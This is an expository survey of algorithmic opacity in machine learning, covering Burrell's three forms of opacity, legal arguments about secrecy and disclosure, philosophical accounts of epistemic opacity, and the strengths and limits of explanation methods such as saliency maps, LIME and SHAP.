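# Algorithmic opacity and the black box problem in machine learning

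## What makes an algorithm opaque?

An algorithm is opaque when someone with a stake in its output cannot tell how or why it produced that output. An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure for turning an input into an output, and the outputs that matter here are mostly judgements about people, such as whether an applicant is a good credit risk, how high a business ranks in search results, or how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. Writers often call an opaque system a black box because observers can see its inputs and outputs but can't see or can't understand how it gets from one to the other. The person who can't tell may be the applicant, a regulator, an official who has to act on the output, or even the engineer who built the system.

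These people don't understand the algorithm for different reasons, and a remedy for one may not help with another. *How the machine ‘thinks’* (Burrell, 2016), published in *Big Data & Society*, is the best-known attempt to classify the reasons. It separates deliberate secrecy, a lack of technical training, and a mismatch between how machine learning works and how people reason.

### Learned rules

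Burrell writes about classifiers, programs that assign inputs to categories, such as spam or not spam. Programmers can write a classifier's rules themselves. A hand-written spam filter might block any email that contains a certain phrase, and anyone who reads code can find that rule and dispute it. Philosophical Disquisitions (2016), a blog that discussed Burrell's article, describes machine learning as a change from "top down" to "bottom up," in which the programmer supplies a few starting principles and the program derives its own rules from a large set of examples.

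For a spam filter, the examples are emails that people have already labelled. The program converts each email into features, which are measured properties such as the presence of a particular word. Each feature has a weight, a number that determines how strongly it pushes the result one way or the other. Training adjusts the weights repeatedly until the program makes few mistakes on the labelled examples. A neural network arranges this arithmetic in layers. Each node adds up its weighted inputs, transforms the total and passes it to the next layer. The nodes in the middle layers are called hidden nodes, although anyone who has the model file can inspect their weights.

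### Burrell's three forms

Secrecy is the most familiar cause of opacity. A company or state agency knows, at least in outline, how its system works but does not disclose it. Burrell proposes opening the code to scrutiny, through regulation if necessary. If publishing the code in full would cause harm, a trusted auditor could examine the system and keep its details confidential.

Publishing code doesn't help people who can't read it. Reading and writing code are specialist skills, and most people affected by a classifier don't have them. Burrell recommends addressing this technical illiteracy by teaching computational thinking more widely, so that more of the public, and more of the professions that serve it, can follow what a program does.

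Neither remedy removes the remaining form of opacity, which Burrell locates in the mismatch between mathematical optimisation in high dimensions (many features at once) and human-scale reasoning. The training procedure looks for whatever combination of weights gives the fewest errors, and nothing in that search favours combinations that a person would recognise as reasons. Even when the code is short and clear and the data is legible, a trained reader may be unable to understand how the two interact. This is close to what the philosopher Paul Humphreys calls epistemic opacity. Burrell's suggestions for this form are more modest. Designers can strip a model down to the features that matter most, investigators can test its results for discrimination without following its logic, and institutions can decline to use machine learning in certain critical areas.

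### A digit recogniser and a spam filter

Burrell supports the claim about mismatch by examining how two small classifiers work. One is a neural network that recognises handwritten digits. Each image is a grid of 8 by 8 pixels, and the brightness of each pixel is one feature, for a total of 64. The network has 25 hidden nodes between the pixels and the answer. Each hidden node has a weight for every pixel, which makes 1,600 weights, not counting those between the hidden nodes and the answer.

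People explaining how they tell a 6 from a 1 will probably mention a loop at the bottom or a single upright stroke. Burrell looked at the weights of the hidden nodes in a digit-recognition network and found that individual nodes don't pick out loops or strokes. When she trained the network again on the same data, the weights came out different.

Training typically starts from random numbers, and many settings of the weights recognise digits about equally well. Two hidden nodes can also trade places, along with their weights, without changing any output. The differing weights in the second result therefore don't prove that the two networks behave differently. They do show that a question like "what is node 12 for?" has no fixed answer, so an explanation of that node may be useless after the next training run.

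The spam filter is far simpler, which makes it the more telling case. It is a linear classifier with a vocabulary of 1,899 words. Each word has one weight, and the score of an email is a plain sum:

score = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₈₉₉x₁₈₉₉

Here each x is 1 if the word appears in the email and 0 if it doesn't, each w is that word's weight, and b is a constant that sets the starting score. If the score passes a threshold, the email goes to the spam folder. The model has no hidden nodes, and a patient person could do the calculation by hand.

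In Burrell's trained spam filter, "our" has a weight of 0.500810 and "click" has 0.464474, so an email with both words moves about 0.965 towards spam. "Nigeria" has a weight of -0.001861, so it moves an email slightly away from spam, by roughly 1/270 of the amount that "our" moves it towards spam. Yet many people associate the country's name with email fraud in which a stranger offers a share of a fortune in return for help moving it.

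Burrell also ran a real scam email through the filter, which classed it as spam. When she deleted the references to money and the word "please", the email passed, even though it was still a scam. The deleted words had added to its spam score, and without them the score fell below the threshold.

Burrell concludes that explaining such a filter by listing its most heavily weighted words can give false reassurance. "Click" looks reasonable, since advertisers want people to click, and a few words like it may satisfy a reader. But the list omits nearly all of the 1,899 weights, and small weights add up, so ten words at 0.05 each would count as much as "our". The list also doesn't show that the filter contains no representation of a scam. Readers who apply their own idea of a scam will predict the filter's behaviour wrongly, as the "Nigeria" example shows.

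Burrell's evidence is thin in some respects. Both classifiers come from exercises for teaching machine learning, and the emails come from an old corpus. Commercial spam filters use many signals besides individual words, and current neural networks have billions of weights, while the digit recogniser has fewer than two thousand. The scam test used only one email. This evidence can't establish how often real systems behave in surprising ways, or whether better tools could find order in the hidden nodes. But Burrell had all the code and data, and the training to read them, so the exercises do show that this kind of opacity can arise without secrecy or great size.

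### Pasquale's black boxes

For most people who encounter an algorithm, the first obstacle to understanding it is secrecy. In *The Black Box Society*, the law professor Frank Pasquale (2015) starts from two meanings of "black box". It can be a recording device, like the ones in aircraft, or a system whose inputs and outputs we can observe without being able to tell how one becomes the other. He argues that people now live with both. Firms and governments record people in ever finer detail, while those people have little idea what happens to the records. He compares this to a one-way mirror.

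*The Black Box Society* follows the pattern through reputation, search and finance. Pasquale writes that a bad credit score may cost a borrower hundreds of thousands of dollars, yet the borrower will never understand exactly how the lender's supplier calculated it. He grants that scoring by formula displaced some of the openly prejudiced lending of the past. According to Rubel's (2016) review of the book, he worries more that credit-scoring techniques have spread to marketing and employment, where the rules on credit reporting don't apply. In search, a business that doesn't appear in Google's unpaid results can't tell whether the ranking formula left it out or Google manipulated the results against a competitor. In finance, the leading example is the computer models that banks used for mortgage-backed securities before the 2008 crash. People trusted the models' outputs even though no individual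 analyst could understand the models.

Pasquale describes three strategies for keeping a black box closed. Real secrecy uses a barrier such as a lock or a password. Legal secrecy obliges people who know something not to disclose it. Obfuscation hides the answer among other material, as when a firm responds to a request for information with 30 million pages of documents. He calls the result of all three opacity, which he defines as "remediable incomprehensibility".

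Unlike Burrell, Pasquale treats opacity as something that people brought about and that law could undo. He says that for technology companies, complexity matters less than secrecy. That may be true of a ranking formula that engineers adjust by hand, but it fits learned weights much less well, as the digit recogniser shows. His treatment of finance, however, comes close to Burrell's third form of opacity. Banks have responded to disclosure rules by making their transactions more complicated, so transparency alone can backfire. Pasquale suggests that a deal too complex to explain to outsiders may be too complex to permit. Burrell's proposal to keep machine learning out of some critical areas follows the same reasoning.

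For systems that stay in use, he wants important decisions to be made intelligible to independent reviewers soon, and entered in a public record over the following years and decades. These reviewers would fill the role of the trusted auditor in Burrell's article.

Rubel doubts that the black box metaphor can explain this much. Obscurity in search matters largely because Google and Apple dominate their markets, and obscurity in hiring matters because workers have little bargaining power. Trade secrets, complexity and deliberate concealment are also quite different sources of obscurity. Rubel then asks the more pointed question of what transparency is for. If its purpose is to produce better outcomes, giving a regulator access might be enough, or regulation unrelated to transparency might work better. If its purpose is to respect people by not governing their lives through secret formulas,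 each of them is owed an explanation, whether or not they can use it. A confidential audit serves the first purpose but does very little for the second.

### Is the secrecy justified?

Organisations that keep their systems secret usually argue that people would game a system if they knew how it worked, and that competitors would copy it. New York City officials have used both arguments to defend the secrecy of the algorithm that assigns pupils to schools.

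Gaming is a real risk. Burrell's edited email demonstrates it, since a scammer with the list of weights would know which words to drop. Pasquale also accepts that some secrecy is warranted, because he doesn't want terrorists to know exactly what security agents are looking for. But he asks whether financiers keep their dealings opaque "precisely to avoid or to confound regulation". If they do, they have caused the public's ignorance, and it can't justify leaving them alone.

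Suspicion doesn't tell a court or a regulator which claims of secrecy to believe. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, offer a way to sort them. Their starting point is that a decision-maker hardly ever measures the thing it cares about. It uses a proxy, a stand-in such as a test score for ability at a job. Disclosure creates a serious risk of gaming only if four conditions hold together:

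- the proxy is loose enough to leave room for manipulation;
- the disclosed features are ones that people can change;
- changing them is worth the cost;
- the change improves a person's result without making them any more deserving of it.

A filter based on single words meets all four conditions, but many other systems don't. Applicants can't change their age, and those who respond to disclosure by learning a skill the job requires aren't gaming the system. Cofone and Strandburg give the example of a charity that wants to hire people devoted to community service. If it looks for a single ten-hour stint of volunteering, applicants can easily fake devotion. If it looks for ten hours a week over five years, it can publish the rule, because hardly anyone would volunteer that much just to get the job.

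They are equally wary of the appeal to trade secrets. The law protects trade secrets partly so that innovators can recover their investment before rivals copy their work. This protection is meant to wear off as rivals take products apart or reach the same idea independently. But rivals have no product to take apart when the secret is a decision system. Its outputs are scattered among thousands of individuals, and often only the operator holds the data needed to judge them. Secrecy can therefore last much longer than the investment justifies. The argument mostly doesn't apply when a government pays a contractor for a custom-built system, because the contract has already covered the cost of innovation.

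Cofone and Strandburg treat this as a principal-agent problem, in which one party acts on behalf of another who can't easily check the work. Here the agent is whoever designs or runs the system, and the principal is the public. Under their test, the operator first publishes information that reveals neither the formula nor how to game it. This includes how its decisions are distributed across social groups and an error profile (the rates of false positives and false negatives, overall and for each group). High error rates, an imbalance between the two kinds of error, or differences between groups create a presumption in favour of further disclosure. The operator can rebut it by justifying the pattern. Criminal courts, for instance, have a good reason to prefer freeing the guilty to jailing the innocent. Otherwise, the operator must disclose more, perhaps in stages, and perhaps with the sensitive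 details going only to an oversight body.

The breakdown by group matters because an overall average can hide large differences between groups. In one illustration, a system is 90% accurate overall, but 97% accurate for one group and 65% accurate for another. (These figures imply that the first group makes up about 78% of the people judged.) Similar overall error rates can also hide differences in the kind of error. COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, had similar overall error rates for black and white defendants. But its mistakes about black defendants were more often false predictions that they would reoffend, while its mistakes about white defendants were more often false predictions that they would not.

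Finding such a pattern doesn't require interpreting the model's weights, so the test also works on systems that are opaque in the way Burrell found the digit recogniser to be. Cofone and Strandburg think operators exaggerate this kind of opacity. Designers choose how complicated a model to use, and they can always disclose what they trained it to predict and on which data.

However, a disparity in error rates is weaker evidence of bad faith than it looks. If police rearrest members of one group more often than members of another, an imperfect score that means the same thing for both groups will generally produce unequal error rates, even if its designer is conscientious. This is a good reason to keep the presumption rebuttable, as Cofone and Strandburg do. It also means that much of the argument will come at the justification stage and will be about which errors a society prefers to tolerate.

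Some operators will say that they don't know their error rates. Cofone and Strandburg would count that against them, and suggest that policymakers might ban the continued use of an algorithm without an error profile. Error rates are harder to determine in hiring, because an employer never finds out how the applicants it rejected would have performed. That leaves only the distribution of decisions across groups, which anyone with the records can calculate, but rejection counts alone can't distinguish a biased filter from an accurate one.

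## What stays unknown when the code is open, and does it matter?

Suppose a lender discloses everything about the model that scores its applicants: the code, the trained weights, the data and the error rates for every group. The readers are engineers, so neither secrecy nor a lack of training prevents them from understanding it. Anything they still can't understand falls under Burrell's third form of opacity, the mismatch between optimisation and human reasoning. Philosophers of science met the same problem in computer simulations and distinguished several kinds of ignorance, some much easier to remedy than others. They disagree about how much the remaining ignorance matters if the system gives good answers.

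### Opaque to whom, and when?

Discussions of opacity usually start from a definition that Paul Humphreys gave in 2009, mainly with scientific simulations in mind. A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person doesn't then know all of its epistemically relevant elements. Carlos Zednik's *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019) applies this definition to machine learning. It takes an element to be something like a step between input and output, and counts it as relevant if the person could cite it to explain another step or the final result. So a loan model can be opaque to an applicant but not to its developer, or opaque to the developer in March but no longer in June.

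Humphreys reserved the term essential opacity for cases where beings like us can't possibly know all the relevant elements. Zednik reads this as practical impossibility, due to limited time, money and computing power. For example, working through a billion multiplications by hand is logically possible but would take longer than a lifetime. On this reading, better tools can turn essential opacity into ordinary opacity.

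The word "all" makes the definition demanding. If every multiplication is relevant, a large spreadsheet is opaque to the accountant who wrote it. Humphreys also described simulations as too fast for people to follow, but speed can't be the real obstacle, as Kathleen Creel argues in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*. Even the simplest calculation on a modern computer is too fast to follow, but people can examine it afterwards.

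Humphreys later wrote of representational opacity in deep neural networks, which have several hidden layers. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (Ratti, 2026) explains that in most scientific models a variable stands for something specific, such as the number of rabbits in a valley. A network's representations are distributed, meaning that many nodes together represent one feature and each node helps represent many. They are also implicit, so researchers need further inference to work out what a pattern refers to, and they often don't know how to make it.

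Burrell saw a small case of this when the hidden nodes of a digit recogniser didn't pick out loops or strokes. Humphreys distinguishes what nobody has worked out yet from what nobody could work out. He also suggests that a network's internal patterns may correspond to real aspects of the world for which people have no concepts. This conjecture is hard to test because researchers can't tell a pattern they haven't yet interpreted from one they never will.

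### Three kinds of transparency in a loan model

Creel sets secrecy and technical illiteracy aside and asks what a skilled person might still want to know about a program. She distinguishes functional, structural and run transparency. To see how a program can have one kind without another, suppose a loan model takes an applicant's income, date of birth and home address and returns a risk score between 0 and 1.

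Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm as a whole, meaning the high-level rules that turn inputs into outputs. Creel points out that a machine learning system contains at least two algorithms, one that guides the training and one that results from it. The lender's engineers know the training algorithm because they chose it, but they may not know what rule it has produced for combining income with age.

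Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out the algorithm. The engineers might know that the system fills in a missing income with the regional average, but not that another part of the program runs earlier and turns every blank into a zero.

Run transparency is knowledge of what happened when a program ran on a particular occasion, including the data and hardware used. The program may expect a date of birth as YYYYMMDD, a detail borrowed from Zednik. If a clerk types DDMMYYYY, the applicant gets a meaningless score even though the algorithm and code are sound. Hardware can also fail. *Contextual Trust* (2023) repeats Creel's example of cosmic rays that corrupt a sensitive detector.

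None of these kinds of knowledge guarantees the others. Programmers can write the same algorithm in many ways, so knowing the algorithm doesn't reveal how the code works. Software can also lose functional transparency without machine learning. Climate models, for example, are built up piece by piece, and programmers keep them running with kludges, local fixes that work but have no theoretical motivation. After enough kludges, a model may not follow the tidy algorithm it appears to follow.

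This separation helps someone contesting a refusal, because a log of the run can reveal a mistyped date even if nobody understands the network. A regulator can't use the log to determine whether the learned rule penalises people born abroad, which is a functional question.

### Different people, different questions

Zednik starts from the people involved rather than the program. He borrows from David Marr, who studied vision and held that explaining an information-processing system means answering different questions at different levels. Marr's computational level covers what the system does and why, while lower levels cover how it does it and where in the machinery. Zednik matches these questions to people's roles, using a loan model as his example.

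| Person | Question | What would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Clerk who enters applications | What does the system do? | The date format, and which output to pass on |
| Loan officer | Why does it give this output? | That a score of 0.794 means a fairly high risk |
| Regulator | Why does it give this output? | Whether it associates a foreign birthplace with high risk |
| Applicant | Why does it give this output? | Which circumstances, such as a low income, led to the refusal |
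| Engineer | How, and where, does it do this? | Which internal variables carry the effect, so that the engineer can change them |

Zednik uses "why" for questions about the model's surroundings, specifically which regularity in the world its behaviour follows. He illustrates this with a well-known story, probably apocryphal, about a network that learned to tell friendly tanks from enemy ones. All the photographs of friendly tanks came from a sunny day and all those of enemy tanks from a cloudy one, so the network sorted them by the weather. Someone asking why it worked would have learned more from the sky in the photographs than from a complete list of the network's weights.

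The match between roles and questions is loose. The applicant whose date of birth was entered backwards has a "what" question, although Zednik assigns those to the clerk. Still, his proposal implies that nobody can say whether a model is transparent without specifying who is asking and what they need to do.

### A trained model and its training

In *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, Stein and Raidl (2026) distinguish not knowing which real-world patterns a trained model encodes (prediction opacity) from not understanding how its weights develop during training (learning opacity). Engineers can have the training algorithm, settings, data and source code, which together describe the process completely, and still be unable to say in advance how training will go.

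The rule itself is short. At each step, training changes each weight wᵢ like this:

new wᵢ = old wᵢ − ε × ∂L/∂wᵢ

Here L is the loss, a measure of the model's error, and ∂L/∂wᵢ is the rate at which the loss rises as the weight wᵢ increases. The learning rate ε scales the step. Because ∂L/∂wᵢ can depend on the current values of all the other weights, each weight's change affects how the others change later, and nobody can follow one weight's history separately.

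A short rule can also be very sensitive to where it starts. Stein and Raidl give an example from population biology, in which each generation's size follows from the last:

xₙ₊₁ = 4xₙ(1 − xₙ)

A population that starts at 0.51 stands at about 0.530 after ten generations. One that starts at 0.52 stands at about 0.996.

Stein and Raidl cite a similar finding for networks. In a 2010 experiment by Xavier Glorot and Yoshua Bengio, the scheme for drawing the random starting weights changed the error on new data by up to 12%. In 2015 Kaiming He and colleagues found that a network learned its task under one scheme but not under another that differed in a single parameter. These experiments show that a different start can lead to different behaviour, which Burrell's retrained network left open. However, they compared different schemes, not repeated draws from the same one. Engineers now use the better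 schemes routinely, so people can evidently gain some control over training without understanding it.

Stein and Raidl attribute learning opacity to feedback between weights and sensitivity to the starting weights and training data. They suspect that some of this opacity cannot be eliminated, because removing these properties would fundamentally change how networks learn.

### Can an opaque model explain anything?

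Scientists use deep networks too, and some worry that a model nobody understands can't help anyone understand the thing it predicts. Emily Sullivan argues in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* that it can, and that the main obstacle is link uncertainty, a lack of evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon.

Her first case is a very simple model by Thomas Schelling, who wanted to know why so many cities are segregated. He simulated a neighbourhood with two types of coin on a checkerboard, where a coin moves if more than 70% of its neighbours are of the other type. After enough moves the board is segregated, even though no coin moves merely because it is in a minority. This shows how segregation could arise from individual preferences. Finding out whether it does arise that way requires evidence from real cities, and the first, limited evidence came many years later. Knowing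 whether Schelling used coins or a computer wouldn't have helped answer that question.

Sullivan then compares three deep networks that she considers equally opaque. One classifies photographs of moles as melanoma or harmless. Doctors already know a lot about how a mole's appearance relates to cancer, so the link is strong, and the network can help explain why a particular mole needs a biopsy. The link has limits, since the training images showed mainly white skin and the network is unreliable on other skin tones.

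Deep Patient, a network that predicts 78 medical problems from hospital records, has a weaker link to the diseases it predicts. Its designers trained it on the records of more than 700,000 patients, and it improved predictive accuracy by 15%. Yet it had trouble predicting uncomplicated diabetes, which should have been easy. The designers guessed that because doctors screen for diabetes at routine check-ups, the frequency of tests did little to predict who would develop it. If so, the network partly tracks doctors' decisions to order tests instead of the diseases.

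The link is weakest for a network that Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski trained on photographs from dating websites. Given five pictures each of a gay man and a straight man, it could tell which was which 91% of the time, compared with 83% for women. Wang and Kosinski took this as support for a theory that exposure to hormones before birth shapes sexual orientation. But the network also responded to grooming and to the conventions of profile pictures, which have nothing to do with those hormones, so its accuracy provides very little evidence about the origins of sexual orientation.

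The comparison shows that the link matters. It can't show that opacity is unimportant, because all three networks are opaque, and testing a factor's effect requires varying it. Sullivan's critics make this point, and they also reject the analogy with Schelling. Schelling chose his rules and could state them in a sentence, whereas nobody can state the rule by which a network recognises digits. Nobody could list its answer for every possible image either, since there are about 10²³⁶ black-and-white images of 28 by 28 pixels.

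Their more damaging objection is that the link can't be established without knowing how the model works. To find out whether Deep Patient tracks disease or doctors' habits, someone has to learn which features it uses. Until then, the network may be right for reasons that won't hold in new cases. Good test results are only partly reassuring, because researchers don't fully understand why networks do well on new data. In 2017 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues trained networks on images with randomly shuffled labels. The networks fitted these labels, which they could do only by memorising them. So networks have enough capacity to memorise their training data, yet with the correct labels they learn something that carries over to new images. The standard statistical theory couldn't account for the difference.

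How much this weakens Sullivan's argument depends on what counts as understanding. Her critics accept that an opaque network can point scientists to correlations worth investigating, but deny that it explains why a patient fell ill. Jensen (2026) argues in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty* that the gap is instead in people's knowledge of the causal mechanism behind a dependency the network has found in the data. If that is right, reading the weights won't be enough, and researchers will have to study the disease itself.

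### Rules that are clear but strange

Suppose the lender's network turns out to follow a one-line rule: refuse anyone who filled in the form in capital letters. Anyone can understand this rule and predict the network's decisions. But writing in capitals still doesn't seem like a reason to refuse someone a loan, even if applicants who do so default more often.

*The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (Selbst and Barocas, 2018) separates two complaints that people tend to conflate. A model is inscrutable when its rules are too complex and numerous for a person to follow. It is nonintuitive when a person can follow the rules, but they rest on a statistical relationship that defies intuition. Selbst and Barocas avoid "counterintuitive" because it suggests the opposite of what people expect, and most people have no expectation about capital letters and loans. Burrell's spam filter is both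 inscrutable and nonintuitive, because it has too many weights to keep in mind and the weight for "Nigeria" is baffling even on its own.

A clear description of the rules solves only the problem of inscrutability. Selbst and Barocas observe that people usually judge the rules described to them by intuition. For example, income seems a fair basis for a loan, and race doesn't. Intuition works for obviously good or bad rules but fails on strange ones. Strange rules are often what makes machine learning valuable, because it finds patterns that nobody would have thought of.

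Their remedy is for developers to document how the model came about, including what the finished model doesn't show, such as the options they rejected and the constraints they worked under. For the capital-letters rule, developers might record whether anyone checked that capitals weren't standing in for age or first language, and why the lender counted one late payment as a default. Such documents can show that the developers took care, but not that the pattern will last, and they are written by the company that profits from the rule. Establishing whether capital letters have any lasting connection with default requires evidence from outside the model, the kind Sullivan asks for.

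### The case for accepting opacity

Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain, and they still don't know exactly why lithium steadies mood. The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine should likewise judge diagnostic software more by its confirmed accuracy than by whether anyone can explain how it works. Ratti gives an example from cancer genomics, where some models can sort tumours into molecular classes even though they are too complex for biologists to extract a mechanism from. Researchers can then compare these classes with clinical and laboratory measures.

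Doboszewski and Elder (2026), in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, defend a similar view for a harder case, since nobody can observe a black hole up close to check an image of it. They draw on computational reliabilism, the view that people are justified in believing an algorithm's results if it gives trustworthy results most of the time. But they would trust opaque methods only where other methods provide independent checks.

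All these arguments assume that someone can check the results. A biopsy can check a mole diagnosis independently of the software. A drug trial compares patients who took the drug with patients who didn't, and the drug will be the same chemical next year. Checking is harder for a lender because, like an employer, it sees results only for the people it accepted, and the patterns may change with the economy.

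John Zerilli and colleagues defend opacity by comparing machines with people. Judges and doctors can't inspect their own brains, and their accounts of their decisions are often unreliable. People accept one another's reasons without asking how the brain produced the decision, so Zerilli and colleagues think that demanding more from software is a double standard. In *Deep opacity in AI*, Müller (2025) grants that human abilities here "are not too impressive", but notes that what people must justify depends on the stakes, with the strictest demands in areas such as law. Zednik objects that sceptics like Zerilli overlook how many different people need to know something about a system, and for how many purposes.

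The comparison with people also assumes that software goes wrong in roughly the same ways, so that appeals, questioning and a track record would catch its errors too. Ratti describes two errors that don't fit this assumption. A network may diagnose cancer from non-medical information that someone left in the scan by mistake. It may also change its answer when someone alters a few pixels too slightly for a person to notice. An explanation such as "it looked like a tumour" would be false in the first case and unhelpful in the second.

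Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh defend a double standard for some situations, including automated driving. Errors like Ratti's are a good reason to side with them. If a driver misreads a road sign, a court can ask what the driver saw, and other drivers will probably read the sign correctly. But when a vision system misreads it, every car with the same software may do so too. Engineers will struggle to repair the fault without knowing which internal step failed, and an explanation in terms of reasons doesn't identify that step. The case for a double standard makes its own assumption about validation, that tests will miss some failures that inspection could find. The case gets weaker as the tests cover more driving conditions.

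In a later article, *Inductive risk, understanding, and opaque machine learning models*, Sullivan argues that a model needs more outside validation and more transparency when its mistakes have worse consequences. By that standard, a lender's model needs more of both than a spam filter. The lender could start by making loans to a small random sample of the people its model would refuse. It would then learn how many of them repay, which it otherwise never sees, though some of the loans would go bad.

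## Can a black box be explained, or should it be replaced?

Engineers who can't follow a model can keep it and use a separate method to explain each output afterwards, which is called post-hoc explanation. Or they can replace it with an interpretable model, built so that a person can follow how it reaches each output. Both approaches are meant to address the mismatch Burrell described between optimisation and human reasoning.

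### What would count as success?

*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) distinguishes several properties that researchers call interpretability. A model is simulatable if a person could work through its whole calculation from the input and weights in a reasonable time. It is decomposable if every input, weight and step makes intuitive sense by itself. Algorithmic transparency concerns the training process, for example whether engineers can prove that it will settle on a single solution.

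Linear models have algorithmic transparency, but they can lack the other two properties, contrary to a common assumption. Burrell's spam filter, for example, has too many weights for anyone to keep in mind. Lipton points out that a long rule list or a deep decision tree can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. Individual weights can also be misleading. The weight that links vaccination to flu risk may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes old age and infancy.

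Post-hoc explanations are hard to judge. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) criticized researchers for relying on "you'll know it when you see it" and proposed three levels of evaluation. Application-grounded tests use real users and real tasks, such as whether doctors make better diagnoses with the explanation. Human-grounded tests give ordinary people a simplified task, such as predicting the model's output from the explanation. Functionally grounded tests use no people and measure a stand-in, such as the depth of a decision tree. This third kind is the cheapest to run, but its results mean little unless someone has shown that the stand-in matters to people.

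### How saliency maps, LIME and SHAP work

A saliency map shows which parts of an image most affect a classifier's output. The basic version, described in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013), takes the network's score for one class, say "husky", and calculates how fast that score would change if each pixel changed slightly. It then colours the pixels by the size of the effect. Training uses the same kind of calculation, but for changes to the weights instead of the pixels.

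LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*, works on any classifier because it only needs to query it. To explain how a model classified an email, LIME does the following:

1. It makes many copies of the email and deletes random words from each.
2. It runs the model on every copy and records the outputs.
3. It gives more weight to copies that are closer to the original.
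4. It fits a small linear model, limited to a few words, to the weighted results.

LIME uses the weights of the small model as its explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues tried it on a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy. The explanation showed, as the accuracy figure had not, that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting", which came from message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the "Atheism" class.

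SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, borrows a formula that Lloyd Shapley devised for dividing a payoff among cooperating players. Here the features are the players, and the payoff is the difference between this output and the average output. The share of feature i is:

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

M is the number of features, and the sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out feature i. The term v(S) is the model's expected output when only the features in S are known. The fraction makes the result an average over every order in which the features could become known.

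Suppose a lender's model gives applicants an average score of 0.50 and gives one applicant 0.10. Knowing only her income would lower the expected score to 0.40, and knowing only her debts would lower it to 0.30. If income is added first, it accounts for a drop of 0.10. If it is added after debt, it accounts for a drop of 0.20, from 0.30 to 0.10. Income's SHAP value is the average of these two changes, −0.15. The same calculation gives −0.25 for debt, and the two values add up to −0.40, the full difference between her score and the average.

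The calculation is easy with two features, but the number of sets doubles with each added feature and exceeds a million with 20. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) notes that the exact calculation is NP-hard in general, meaning that no efficient method is known for all cases. Software therefore approximates it.

### Maps that ignore the model

A saliency map that highlights a bird looks like evidence that the network recognised the bird. To test this, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, erased what the network had learned by replacing its trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output backwards, and compared the maps before and after.

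Maps based on plain gradients changed, as they should, and so did those from GradCAM, which uses gradients at a late layer. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative values on its way back through the network, produced the same maps however many layers the researchers randomised. With integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one, the outline of the bird remained, but the signs that separate evidence for a class from evidence against it no longer matched those in the original map.

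Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on shuffled labels until they had memorised more than 95% of them. Guided backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten digit as relevant to the prediction, even though the networks had learned nothing general about digits. An edge detector, which uses no trained model, produces similar images.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) weakened the case against some methods by finding that the results of the weight test depend on the data. Guided backpropagation passed when the images contained several objects and only one determined the label. Researchers still use the test, for instance in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), but a pass shows only that a map depends on the weights, not that it describes their effect correctly.

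### Questions about people who don't exist

A different weakness of LIME and SHAP is that their explanations can depend on the model's outputs for unrealistic inputs. Most models can't run with missing features, so when SHAP treats a feature as unknown, the software has to fill in a value. The common approximations treat features as independent and take values from other records, which can produce a 20-year-old with thirty years of employment. LIME's random changes can do the same. The training data contains no such people, so the model's outputs for them may be arbitrary.

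Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, showed how far an explanation can depart from a model's real decisions. They built classifiers that judged real people by a single sensitive feature and artificial records by an innocuous one. In one dataset, of 6,172 defendants in Florida, the sensitive feature was race. The classifier they tested with LIME followed the race-only rule for every real defendant in the test set, yet LIME ranked the innocuous feature first every time. The version they tested with SHAP followed the rule for 91% of defendants, and SHAP failed to rank race first for 84%.

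These classifiers were designed to deceive, so the experiment can't show how often explanations of ordinary models are wrong. It does show that a model can discriminate even when its explanation looks innocent. Comparing the decisions for real black and white defendants would have revealed the discrimination in this case immediately.

The problem has persisted beyond the software of 2019. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists unrealistic inputs and the choice of baseline (the reference input for comparison) among the hidden choices that make explanations fail. It recommends keeping inputs close to real data and stating the baseline clearly.

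### Limits that better software can't remove

Some failures would remain even if SHAP's calculations were exact. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) studied methods that are both complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if the features' shares add up to the difference between the model's output and the average output. It is linear if each feature gets the share it would get alone when the model adds up separate effects.

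The problem appears even in a model with one feature. Suppose a model scores people on income alone and gives an applicant 0.6, when the average score is 0.5. Completeness requires the features' shares to add up to that difference, so income's share must be +0.1. The share is the same whether a slightly higher income would raise or lower her score, because it compares her score with the average and doesn't measure how the score changes near her income.

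Bilodeau and colleagues proved that for any model class flexible enough to include such cases, as neural networks generally are, these methods can't guarantee better than random guessing about how the output responds to a feature. The theorem doesn't apply to linear models. A worst-case result might matter little in practice, so they also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets. SHAP and integrated gradients came close to random guessing when used to judge whether to raise or lower a feature and whether the feature mattered. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did better on simple tabular data, but no method did better on images. The researchers recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then querying the model directly, for example by changing the income and running it again.

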